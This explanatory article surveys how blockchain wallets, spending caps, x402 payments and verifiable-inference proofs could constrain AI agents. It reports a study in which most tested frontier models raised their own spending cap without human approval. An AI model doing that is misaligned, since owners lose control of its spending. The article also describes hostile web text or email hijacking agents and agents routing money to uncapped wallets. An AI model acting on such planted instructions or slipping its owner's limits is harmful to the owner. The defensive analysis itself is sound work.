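# Blockchain and cryptoeconomic mechanisms for constraining autonomous AI agents

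## Public ledgers, AI agents and the proposal to limit one with the other

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as payments or web requests. A public ledger, or blockchain, is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep and that no single party can rewrite. Some developers and researchers propose using ledgers to constrain agents. If an agent has to act through a ledger, its operator (the person or organisation that deploys it, funds it and is responsible for it) can set rules there in advance that hold whatever the model outputs. But because nobody controls the ledger, an agent with its own money on it may be hard to switch off.

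*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university researchers and staff of blockchain companies, starts with contracts between people. These leave a great deal unsaid, which mostly works because people share unwritten rules and a court or a platform can step in when something goes wrong. An AI lawyer, by contrast, needs explicit training to learn what a human lawyer knows without being told, that invented citations will sink a case. The designers of public ledgers could not rely on unwritten rules or courts, so they wrote rules to be executed literally, using cryptography to make some actions impossible and financial penalties to make others expensive. Such rules might also constrain software that takes them literally, but this is still mostly a hope. The survey finds that decentralised technology has served mainly to handle payments between agents,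 and that it does not in itself strengthen the training and filters that now constrain models.

### What a ledger does

Allen and colleagues compare a blockchain to a bulletin board. People post signed messages, called transactions, and the computers on the network follow a common procedure to agree on their order. Nobody can take a message down afterwards. The board is useful for money because it guarantees that every viewer sees the same finished record, so nobody can spend the same coin twice, and that every valid transaction eventually gets in, even if some of the computers' owners want to keep it out. The owners, called validators, earn fees for maintaining the record, and on many ledgers they also put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

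To move funds, the holder of an account signs a transaction with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature without learning the key. A wallet is an account controlled by either a key or a program on the ledger. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) compares this with the web services that agents already use. A web service can issue a password that opens only some functions and cancel it later, whereas anyone who has a private key controls the money. Errors are also more serious on a blockchain because a finished transaction cannot be undone. The queue of waiting transactions is public, so traders can spot an agent's order and profit by placing their own just ahead of it.

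A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that holds funds and executes exactly as written when somebody calls it. Ethereum, the ledger at the centre of most of these proposals, made such programs common. Every validator runs each call, which makes the result the same everywhere but also makes it expensive. The network charges a fee (gas) for every step of computation. A large language model requires far too much computation to run this way, so in practice the agent's model runs on an ordinary computer elsewhere, and the ledger receives only what the agent signs and sends.

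Smart contracts can also read only what is already on the ledger. A contract that insures travellers against delays has no access to flight times, so it needs an oracle, a service that fetches outside information and posts it to the ledger. In a common design, several servers fetch the data separately and a program combines their answers, which protects against a dishonest minority of servers. But an oracle can show only that the data came from a named source. If a weather site wrongly reports rain in New York, the oracle will post the wrong report. A contract can therefore verify on its own that an agent sent $40 on Tuesday, but it needs a person or service to report whether the agent lied to a customer, and it can be no more reliable than that report.

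The money is usually a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one unit of an ordinary currency, nearly always the US dollar. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, is awkward for a program on a budget because its price swings. Agents most often use USDC, issued by the company Circle. Circle keeps the backing for its tokens at large banks, and it can freeze tokens in anyone's wallet. According to Allen and colleagues, Circle and its larger rival Tether freeze tokens to comply with sanctions.

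### One payment, from decision to settlement

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a method for paying over the web. It is named after the status code 402 "Payment Required", which the web's early designers reserved for browsers that would pay for pages as users visited them. Those browsers never caught on. The survey attributes this to the effort of repeatedly deciding whether a page was worth a few cents, which cheaper payment technology did not reduce. An agent can make such decisions quickly, within a policy that the user sets once. Coinbase says it has processed more than 100 million x402 payments, but the total may include purchases by people, because its service accepts human buyers as well as software.

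Suppose an agent is planning a trip and wants a forecast from a paid weather service.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request. The server answers with code 402 and its terms: which token, how much, to whom, and a number that is good for one use only. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives a typical price as 0.01 USDC, or one cent, on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.
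2. The agent decides to buy. Its wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that recipient, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. The developer documentation from Base is explicit that no human needs to approve this step.
3. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that deals with the ledger on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks that the signature is good and that the wallet holds enough money.
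4. The facilitator sends the authorisation to the ledger and, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) describes, pays the gas. The agent therefore needs dollars in its wallet and no ether.
5. The stablecoin's smart contract takes over. It validates the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the one-time number before, and moves the cent. Cronos' *How It Works*, the documentation of another network with the same scheme, lists these checks.
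6. The server sends the forecast. The whole exchange takes seconds.

The order of the last few steps can vary. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, notes that checking a payment and settling it are separate operations, and that a server may prepare the goods before or during settlement. This makes the system fast but leaves a gap, because a web request finishes in milliseconds and a ledger takes longer. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* reports an attack that exploited this gap on a test network. When another party submitted the settlement first, the buyer's money moved but the server still replied "Payment Required".

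A buyer in that position has little recourse on the ledger. The network cannot reverse a payment, and a refund is a second payment that the merchant chooses to send. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, likens x402 to cash for this reason.

### Where the model ends and the contract begins

In the weather example, the boundary is the signature in step 2. Everything before the signature depends on a language model. The model's output can vary between runs on the same input, and hostile text can steer it. After the signature, the contract is deterministic, so the same ledger and signed message always produce the same outcome. Alqithami treats crossing this boundary as the central problem in connecting agents to blockchains.

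The contract can limit how much money a bad decision loses, provided that someone has written the limit into it. It does not make the model wiser or more honest. Nor does it check whether the forecast had any value, whether the user is going on a trip, or whether an instruction hidden in a web page led the agent to buy forecasts all night, so a deceived agent's signature is as valid as any other.

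Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, applies the same reasoning to his own computer in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He worries that a malicious email or message could take over the model that reads it and use the model's access against him. For an agent with an Ethereum wallet, he considers it reasonable to allow up to $100 a day in spending without human confirmation. The wallet software can enforce this limit outside the model's control, whereas an attacker who takes over the model could make it ignore a limit written in its prompt. Buterin would also limit the number and contents of transactions, because they can carry publicly readable data and an agent could leak private information through a series of tiny payments.

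### What "trustless" removes and what it moves

Advocates call these systems trustless, meaning that users do not have to trust a particular party because code, cryptography or many independent checkers replace it. The claim is true of record-keeping, since no bank employee can alter the balance in the agent's wallet and no company can secretly run a different program in place of the published contract.

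But the person who bought the forecast still depended on several others. Circle had to keep its reserves and refrain from freezing the wallet. The facilitator had to pass on the payment, and the weather service had to deliver an accurate forecast, though no contract compelled it to. The buyer also depended on whoever programmed the contract, because a contract runs exactly as written, including any mistakes. According to Alqithami, flaws in smart contracts have already cost users billions of dollars that nobody can recover. Other tools shift trust in a similar way. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running, frees the user from trusting the machine's owner to run the right software, but the user must then trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the building it sits in. Allen and colleagues observe that many ways of making registries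 of agents' reputations practical also amount to appointing trusted authorities again.

Some of the remaining trust in intermediaries is useful for safety. An ordinary payment company can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a pure ledger has nobody with that power. Circle's ability to freeze USDC conflicts with the ideal of trustlessness, but it is also one of the few ways someone could restrain an agent that had escaped its operator's control.

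### Buterin's framework of February 2026

The best-known statement of how Ethereum and AI might fit together is a post that Buterin published on X on 9 February 2026. crypto.news reports that he was answering a suggestion that he should "work on AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Coin Edition's *Buterin Warns Against AGI Race, Pushes Decentralized AI Vision* quotes his objection. He finds the phrase "fundamentally undifferentiated" because it suggests work that somebody else would do two months later anyway. On that view, joining the race would change little except when AGI arrives, and the choice that matters is what kind of AI to build. Buterin names two aims. The first is for AI to leave people free and capable, without machines retiring humanity or authoritarian structures permanently taking power from people. The second is to keep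 the world from blowing up, whether through a superintelligent AI or in some messier way.

ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) sets out the four areas of work he proposed:

- **Private and trustless use of AI.** People would run models on their own machines where they can. Where they cannot, they would pay for remote models with zero-knowledge proofs, short cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which can hide the details behind it, so that the provider could not link one request to the next. The user's device would also check any guarantees the server offers about what it is running.
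- **Ethereum as an economic layer for agents.** Agents would pay for services, hire other agents and put down security deposits, with disputes eventually settled on the ledger. This area includes ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations.
- **Verifying everything oneself.** This is an old ideal among cryptographers, and impractical for people, who cannot read all the code they use. A local model could read it for them, audit contracts and propose transactions without going through a company's website.
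- **Better markets and governance.** Prediction markets and elaborate voting systems look good on paper and run out of human attention in practice. Language models could supply the attention.

Only the first two areas bear directly on restraining agents, and even they are not a close match. The last two are about AI helping people to use ledgers. Buterin wrote that the goal of the second area is "to enable AIs to interact economically", which is a reason to give agents more to do. In that area, deposits and reputations are conditions for doing business with strangers. He places the whole programme under what he calls defensive accelerationism, the policy of speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies ahead of others, and he has separately criticised agents that run without human control. But one of his readers argued more plainly that Ethereum could be a safety system for AI.

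### The case for limits from below

That reader was David Christopher, a writer at the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, whose article *AI's Safety Net Is Fraying* appeared the same week. Anthropic had just released its model Claude Opus 4.6 with a risk report that Christopher found alarming, and the head of a safety team had resigned, writing of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Christopher concludes that competition overrides safety even at a company founded on safety. He argues that governments will not step in either, because the US administration of the day did not want to and because regulation moves more slowly than AI under any administration. Meanwhile, agents are moving onto people's own phones and computers, where they can reach messages, files and photographs. If neither companies nor governments will restrain agents, he reasons, users will need their own tools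 to do it.

He writes that putting $50 in an agent's wallet is fundamentally different from giving the agent $50 worth of access to a bank account. He is right, because the agent can't lose more than the $50 in the wallet even if the model goes wrong, whereas a bank login puts the rest of the balance at risk if the model doesn't follow the instruction to spend only $50.

Still, the comparison sets a careful use of one technology against a careless use of the other. A bank could issue a prepaid card with $50 on it, which would cap the loss just as well. The ledger lets anyone open a wallet without asking a company, and attach more detailed rules than a card issuer is likely to offer. It is an open question whether these advantages outweigh the irreversible payments and the risk of faulty contracts. Allen and colleagues ask supporters of crypto payments, who have so far shown mainly that such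 payments are feasible, to quantify the benefits over centralised alternatives. The $50 limit also does not protect the photographs, since an agent with free access to someone's phone can do serious harm without spending any money.

Bankless also has an interest in the answer. It covers the crypto industry, the article carries a notice from a crypto research sponsor, and Christopher had earlier worked on grants from the foundations behind Ethereum and Solana, a rival ledger. That is a reason for some caution about his claim that Ethereum offers the best guardrails available, though he concedes that using its tools for AI safety was then "a hobbyist craft". The practical part of his case doesn't depend on his pessimism about companies and governments. Even if both do their jobs, a user is better off with an agent that can lose only $50 than with one that can empty an account.

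Proposals that build on this idea try to control agents' money, computation, incentives or records. Some use wallets that limit what an agent can spend, and some require proof that the agent ran the model its operator says it ran. Others require a deposit that somebody loses if the agent misbehaves, or keep public records of who an agent is and what it has done.

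## Wallets that cap what an agent can spend

An ordinary Ethereum account cannot enforce a spending limit, because the network checks little more than whether the account's private key signed the transaction. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, traces attempts since 2017 to remove this restriction through account abstraction, which lets a smart contract serve as an account and apply its own rules about which transactions to accept.

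With such a wallet, the owner and the agent can hold different keys. The owner's key can be used to withdraw the money, change the rules and cancel the agent's access. The agent's key can only be used to request actions from the contract, which rejects any that break the rules. Developers often call this kind of limited key a session key, because the owner grants it for a particular time or task. *Introduction to Smart Sessions*, documentation from the wallet software company Biconomy, lists limits an owner can set on how much money the key can use, which contracts and functions it can call, and when.

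### How the contract checks a payment

The main standard for these wallets is ERC-4337, which is designed to work without any change to Ethereum itself (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, *EIP-4337*, 2021). For example, a travel-planning agent might have a wallet holding $50 in USDC. Its owner could let it spend up to $5 a day, and only on a weather service, a map service and a timetable service.

1. The owner signs a transaction that records the agent's key in the wallet contract, together with the daily cap, the three recipients and an expiry date.
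2. To pay for a forecast, the agent's software fills in a request known as a user operation. This names the wallet, the action and the most the wallet will pay in fees, and it carries a one-time number, as an x402 payment does. The software signs it with the agent's key.
3. The request goes to a bundler, a service that submits requests to the ledger and gets its costs back from the wallets. The bundler first simulates the wallet's validation and drops the request if it would fail. It then packs requests from several wallets into one transaction.
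4. That transaction calls the EntryPoint, a contract that all these wallets share. The EntryPoint has the wallet validate the request, and the wallet confirms that the signature comes from a key the owner registered.
5. The EntryPoint calls the wallet a second time to make the payment. The wallet compares the recipient and the function with its lists and adds the amount to the day's total. If the total stays within $5, the money moves. Otherwise the payment fails and the money stays where it is.

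Validation and payment are separate because the bundler pays the network's fee up front and needs to know it will be repaid. The 2021 draft therefore bars a wallet, during validation, from reading anything that could change between the simulation and the real run, including the time. A daily cap depends on the time, so the wallet has to apply it in step 5. A request that fails at that point still costs a fee, so a malfunctioning agent that keeps requesting forbidden payments could slowly drain the wallet unless the policy also limits fees or a sponsor pays them. The standard allows sponsors, and both Coinbase and Circle sponsor fees for their agent wallets.

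Setting up a contract wallet is also relatively expensive. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 381,489 gas for a simple one, about 18 times the cost of an ordinary transfer. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the owner of an ordinary account sign an authorisation that points the account at a contract's code. The account then follows that code while keeping its address and its money. One of the proposal's stated purposes is to let users create weaker keys, such as one that can spend up to 1% of the balance per day or deal with only one application. Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain servers, dates the proposal's launch on Ethereum to 7 May 2025.

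This convenience is risky because the code gets unrestricted access to the account. Buterin and colleagues warn that few users can check the code themselves, and make the wallet's developer responsible for auditing it. The original private key also keeps full control of the account, so a session key restrains an agent only if the agent cannot use the original key. A later Ethereum proposal would let owners permanently disable the original key's authority over the account.

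### What a spending policy contains

Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a simple policy. The owner sets a spender (here, the agent's account), a token, an allowance, how often the allowance resets, and optional start and end dates. One example allows 10 USDC every seven days. The contract keeps a running total that anyone can look up, and the owner can revoke the permission early. None of these fields restricts who ultimately receives the money, so the travel agent's list of three recipients would need another rule. Some wallets let owners build a policy from separate rules. The *Glossary* for the developer tools of MetaMask, a widely used Ethereum wallet, calls a restriction on delegated authority a "caveat" and the contract that applies it a "caveat enforcer".

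Ethereum's *ERC-8196* proposes a standard policy for agents. The policy lists permitted actions, such as "transfer" and "swap", and allowed and blocked contracts. It also sets a maximum per transaction and start and expiry times. The owner can revoke it at any time. A daily maximum is optional, but leaving it out is a serious weakness because an agent limited to $5 per transaction can then empty a $50 wallet by making ten payments in a minute.

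The proposal also states its maximums in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A USDC payment normally moves no ether; it is an instruction to the USDC contract that includes the amount to transfer. To cap stablecoin spending, a wallet built to this standard would have to read that instruction, because a check on ether alone would not limit these payments. Standards for agents are generally still at an early stage. Of the 13 that Xia and colleagues identified as directly about AI or agents, two had reached final status.

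### Who enforces the limit

A company can apply the same kinds of rules on its own servers. It holds the signing key, or part of it, and declines to sign any payment that breaks the rules. Only payments that pass reach the ledger, but nothing on the ledger would stop the company from signing payments that break the rules.

Coinbase offers both arrangements and compares them in its documentation. Smart contracts evaluate Spend Permissions on the ledger, whereas Coinbase evaluates Policies inside its own secure enclaves. Policies cover any type of transaction and also work on Solana. Spend Permissions cover only token spending on Ethereum and compatible ledgers, but they also work for accounts outside the developer's Coinbase project.

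Coinbase itself enforces the spending caps on its Agentic Wallets, both per transaction and per session. In Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the private keys stay in the company's infrastructure, where the agent cannot reach them. Coinbase also screens every transfer against US sanctions lists before sending it to the ledger. AWS's *SessionLimits* similarly sets a maximum for each payment session on Amazon's cloud. A session cap limits one run of the agent, so the owner's total exposure also depends on how many sessions the agent can start.

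Circle's Agent Wallets work similarly. According to its developer documentation, Circle itself rejects requests that exceed a limit. Its announcement described the policies as "enforced at the wallet layer", which could be misread as meaning that a smart contract enforces them. Signing requires two shares of a key, and the agent never sees either. Circle states that it cannot move the funds without the user's authorisation. Owners can set caps per payment, day, week and month, and can allow or block particular recipients and contracts. The transfer caps count only USDC and its euro counterpart EURC, although the wallet can hold other tokens.

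Circle's checks also apply only to requests that pass through Circle. On Ethereum, an account can grant someone an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a set amount of a token later. Circle counts each new USDC or EURC allowance at its full amount, but it does not cancel old ones, and whoever holds an old allowance can use it without going through Circle. Moving the policy into a wallet contract would not prevent this, because the token's own contract records the allowances and carries out the withdrawals. An owner who puts limits on an existing account should therefore also cancel its old allowances.

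TON, a ledger closely connected with the messaging app Telegram, has a wallet contract for agents that sets almost no spending rules. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a contract that stores the owner's address and a separate operator key for the agent. The owner can withdraw funds, replace the operator key, or deactivate the agent by setting the key to zero. Until the owner acts, the agent has full control of the wallet's contents, with no cap per payment or per day and no list of approved recipients. In TON's documentation the budget is the amount deposited, although The Defiant's *Developers of Telegram's Crypto Wallet Launch Agentic Wallets*, drawing on a press release, reported that users "set a spending budget". TON labels the contracts a developer preview and says no audit of them has been completed.

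A limit in a contract can be much cruder than one on a company's server. The company can use information that a contract does not have, such as an updated sanctions list, and can quickly correct a badly written rule. But a limit in a contract keeps working if the company changes its terms, goes bankrupt or loses control of its servers. For someone who only wants to stop a shopping agent from overspending, Circle's server probably works as well as a contract on most days. A contract is more valuable when the owner has reason to worry about the company itself.

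### The most that the owner can lose

If the contract works as intended and the agent cannot change the policy, the travel agent's owner can calculate the worst case in advance:

maximum loss = the smaller of (balance) and (daily cap × days until revocation)

Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent and spends as much as the wallet allows. If the owner revokes the agent's key after three days, the loss is at most $15. If the owner does nothing, the wallet is empty after ten days and the loss is $50. Without the cap, the attacker could spend the whole $50 in the first minute. The cap therefore reduces the loss only if the owner notices the problem and revokes the key before the wallet is empty.

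"Days" here means the periods between resets of the allowance, and part of a period counts as a whole one. If the allowance resets at midnight, an attacker who has control from 11 p.m. on Monday until 1 a.m. on Wednesday can spend $15 in only 26 hours. Revocation is also a transaction, so the owner needs their own key at hand, and a payment that the agent has already submitted may settle first. If the agent's key expires after seven daily periods, the loss cannot exceed $35, even if the owner never revokes it.

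The formula must count all the money the attacker could reach, including any automatic top-ups from the owner's bank. If the agent draws on the owner's main account through a Coinbase Spend Permission, the balance in the formula is that of the main account, and only the daily cap and the revocation date limit the loss. A separate wallet with a small balance, as TON uses, adds a second limit that holds even if the cap is set wrongly.

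The list of three recipients makes theft less attractive, though it does not change the maximum an attacker can spend. An attacker who can pay only a weather service, a map service and a timetable service can waste the owner's money but will struggle to keep any of it, unless the attacker runs one of the three. The protection is much weaker if the list includes an exchange or a shop that sells gift cards, where the attacker could use an approved payment to buy something easy to resell.

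### Harm that the limit does not cover

The formula counts the dollars leaving one wallet, but it is a poor measure of the damage they do. At one cent per request, $5 a day buys 500 requests, which could be for weather forecasts or for abusive messages sent through a paid messaging service. A recipient list can exclude the messaging service, but many useful services can also be used for harm, and the contract does not check what the agent asks them to do.

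A wallet also does not restrict actions that cost nothing, such as copying the owner's photographs or deleting a company's database. The permissions on the phone or computer have to limit these.

The formula also applies to each wallet separately. TON sets no limit on the number of agents an owner can connect, and each has its own wallet and balance. An owner with twenty agents like the travel planner would have $1,000 at risk and could lose $100 in a day, even if every wallet stayed within its $5 cap. One agent could also control several wallets, but the recipient list stops it from moving money out of the capped wallet into an uncapped one of its own.

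But the agent may also earn money elsewhere. Coinbase's Agentic Wallet comes with a skill for selling a service to other agents. If they pay into the capped wallet, the $5 cap still limits what the agent can spend from it. If the agent can create its own wallet and have customers pay into that, the owner's policy doesn't apply to the money. The owner loses nothing and may never notice, but the cap is no longer a good guide to how much the agent can spend.

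### Changing the cap

Nearly every wallet provides a way to raise the limit, because owners sometimes have good reasons to do so. The procedure for changing the cap is therefore as important as the cap itself. If the agent can carry out that procedure, it can spend more than $5 by raising its own limit.

Changing the spending limits in a contract wallet normally requires the owner's key. This protects the owner only if the agent has no access to that key, either directly or through another program that will use it on request. If a company's server enforces the limits, the protection depends on how the company tells the owner apart from the agent. Coinbase puts the limits in a part of the wallet's interface that agents cannot use. Cobo, which makes another agent wallet, fixes the limits once an agreement with the agent takes effect. That is inconvenient when a task costs more than expected,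 but it gives the agent less to change.

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models with a commercial agent wallet, and nine raised their own spending cap without human approval in at least one run. When an agent can do this, only the wallet's balance limits the loss, whatever the daily cap. TON's advice to deposit only what one can afford to lose is therefore sensible for wallets with more elaborate policies too.

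Owners can also make it easier to tighten a policy than to loosen it. Lowering a cap or revoking a key is rarely dangerous and should take effect immediately. Raising a cap could require either a waiting period, during which the owner is notified and can cancel the change, or a new wallet with a fresh deposit. These precautions cause little inconvenience if the owner seldom needs a higher limit, but a good deal if the agent reaches the limit every day.

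### The cost of narrow limits

The travel agent with three approved recipients cannot buy from a better weather service it has just discovered, nor can it buy a $7 railway timetable. Each refusal either ends the task or makes the agent ask its owner for approval. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes Coinbase's complaint that agents are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". Coinbase was selling a wallet at the time, but the problem is real. Much of the appeal of x402 is that an agent can find an unfamiliar service and pay for it immediately, which a strict list of recipients prevents.

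Writing a good list is also tedious. To let an agent swap tokens through Circle, the owner has to approve every contract involved, separately on each ledger. A swap from USDC needs an allowance, which Circle blocks unless the list includes the USDC contract. But including that contract lets the agent grant allowances to any spender, unless the owner adds another rule about recipients. An owner who adds the contract without knowing about that rule will end up with a less strict policy than the list suggests.

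The way applications ask for permission may also lead users to grant too much. In ERC-7715, the standard behind MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, an application asks the user's wallet for permission to make transactions. The application's developer therefore has a large say in the policy, and a broad permission spares the developer a second request later and the user an interruption. QuillAudits' *Agentic Wallet Security* (2026) lists overbroad session keys and unlimited allowances among the biggest risks of agent wallets. This is the expert judgement of a company that sells security audits, not a count of how often users grant too much, but the incentives make it plausible.

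Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the economic value of these systems comes from enlarging the set of actions that people can safely delegate, which he calls bounded autonomy. On this view, limits and usefulness are less opposed than they may seem, because a limit makes people willing to delegate in the first place. The argument is persuasive for small, repetitive purchases, where the owner can guess the right budget in advance. It applies less well to open-ended work, because the owner does not know which services the agent will need or what they will cost.

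A reasonable compromise is to let small payments through automatically and ask the owner about larger ones, as Buterin does with a threshold of $100 a day. The threshold has to be high enough that requests are rare, or the owner will start approving them without reading. Defaults also matter, since many people will never write a policy. Circle limits a wallet with no custom policy to 100 USDC a month, which is too little for a trading agent but ample for one that buys forecasts at a cent each.

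## Proving which model an agent ran

A spending cap works the same way whichever model an agent runs. The travel agent's owner may have chosen a particular model because it did well in tests, but the agent probably rents that model from a hosting company, which receives a prompt and returns text. Neither the owner nor the wallet contract can identify the model from that text.

A host can save money by secretly running a smaller model, or the same model with its numbers rounded more coarsely. *VeriLLM* (2025) also describes hosts that prune a model's weights or edit customers' prompts for commercial purposes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds routing services that swap in a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with replies in transit. Customers can't reliably detect a substitute by reading its replies, because it may write well too. Help Net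 Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines what the host would have to prove as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training), x is the prompt, r is a random seed and y is the reply. The seed matters because models usually choose among likely words at random, so a host that picked its own seed could try different ones until it got a reply it liked. Verifiable inference is any method that lets an outsider check that this equation holds.

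### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

The host first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, which would change if the weights did. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. If they are secret, the customer needs another reason to believe that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model. *NanoZK* (2026) makes comparing the fingerprint with the advertised model's an explicit step of its checking procedure. A proof over hidden weights establishes only that some set of weights gives this output, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out.

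The host then has to express the model as equations in whole numbers. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying answers even when set to choose the most likely word every time. A proof needs a single right answer, so proof systems replace the model with an integer version, and the host has to serve that version to its customers.

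The equations hold modulo a prime number, meaning that only the remainder after division by the prime counts. This makes the cryptography work, but a dishonest host could exploit it by replacing a number with a wrong one that leaves the same remainder. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2 is a true equation. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A single sum inside a large model can reach about a billion, so Sable also has to prove that no total gets large enough to wrap around.

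Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck lets someone test such a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the host claims that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. The formula f(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1, and it is also defined for all other values of a and b.

1. The host adds up the terms over b and leaves a open, which gives g(a) = 4 + 2a. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
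2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 5. The host now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) equals g(5), which is 14.
3. The host sends h(b) = f(5, b) = 8 − 2b. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The checker picks a random value for b, say 3. Only one claim is left, that f(5, 3) = h(3) = 2, and the checker tests it against the commitment.

A host that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 4 + 3a. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the false line passes only if the checker's random number is that point. Sable draws these numbers from a set of about 2^124, so the chance of that is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof the terms are products of weights and intermediate values, which turns the lines into curves, but the procedure is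 the same. The host also derives the random numbers itself by hashing its own earlier messages, rather than waiting for a checker to send them, and the result is a file that anyone can check later.

Some steps of a model, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these steps, the host proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs. Sable's table has 67 million rows, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) requires more than 100 billion lookups.

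Proving which model ran takes much longer than running it. A main reason, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, is that the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the computation. Another is that AI chips, which are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, are little help with the exact arithmetic modulo a prime that the proof requires.

### What a proof costs in 2026

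In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve and Sable prove much larger models than zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024. The table gives each system's time on one graphics processor (GPU). The zkLLM figures are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others are from Solberg and Help Net Security.

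| System and model | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | No |
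| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | No |

Solberg calculates that Sable on Qwen2.5-32B is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM's largest configuration. Newer hardware explains part of the gain, and Sable's task is easier in one respect because it does not hide the weights. Proving time has fallen more sharply for Llama 4 Maverick. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with that model, whereas FlashProve averages nine seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang report that the startup Attestable has reached 53 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

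Proving which model ran still takes far more computing time than running it. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, and about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is trivial for a decision to move $1 million, but the travel agent would pay six times the price of a forecast to prove that the right model bought it.

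The wait for a proof can also be much longer than the average proving time. FlashProve averages nine seconds per 1,000 tokens by proving 24 requests together, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. An agent can act before the proof is ready, but a contract that requires a valid proof can't release money until the proof arrives.

The systems also differ in how much of a reply they check and what they reveal about the model. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but a reply that the host has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. Sable is less suitable for secret models, because an observer could reconstruct the weights from about 20,000 proofs.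 FlashProve keeps the weights hidden but reveals the model's architecture.

Rounding also changes the model's output. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, against the original's 83.2%, and 88.0% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 88.6%. These losses are small for most purposes, but the proof covers only the integer version, so an owner who relies on safety tests of the original model should want them repeated on that version.

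Allen and colleagues describe a standard pattern for small models such as classifiers, in which a smart contract checks a proof and pays out if it is valid. This is much harder for large models, because every validator would have to read the 134.8 MiB proof and spend 19 seconds checking it. One option is to produce a second, much smaller proof that the first one passed its check. Sable has some of the parts for this but not yet a working system. Another option is to store only a hash of the proof on the ledger, as the company NovaNet did in a demonstration with an agent that decided whether to authorise a payment. The hash commits the agent to one proof, but someone still has to check that proof elsewhere.

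A host could also prove only a random sample of the model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents such proofs for models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each request comes with proofs of eight, chosen at random after the host has fixed its results. A host that ran an entirely different model would fail the check on any layer. One that altered a single layer would have a 90% chance of escaping detection on one request, but only about a 12% chance over twenty.

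### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave avoids most of this work. The model runs at nearly full speed inside a protected part of the processor, and the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it ran.

1. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program it is loading. This hash is known as the measurement, and changing a single line of the program changes it.
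2. The program loads the weights and compares their hash with the expected one. This step is easy to forget, because a measurement of the program alone doesn't settle which weights it used.
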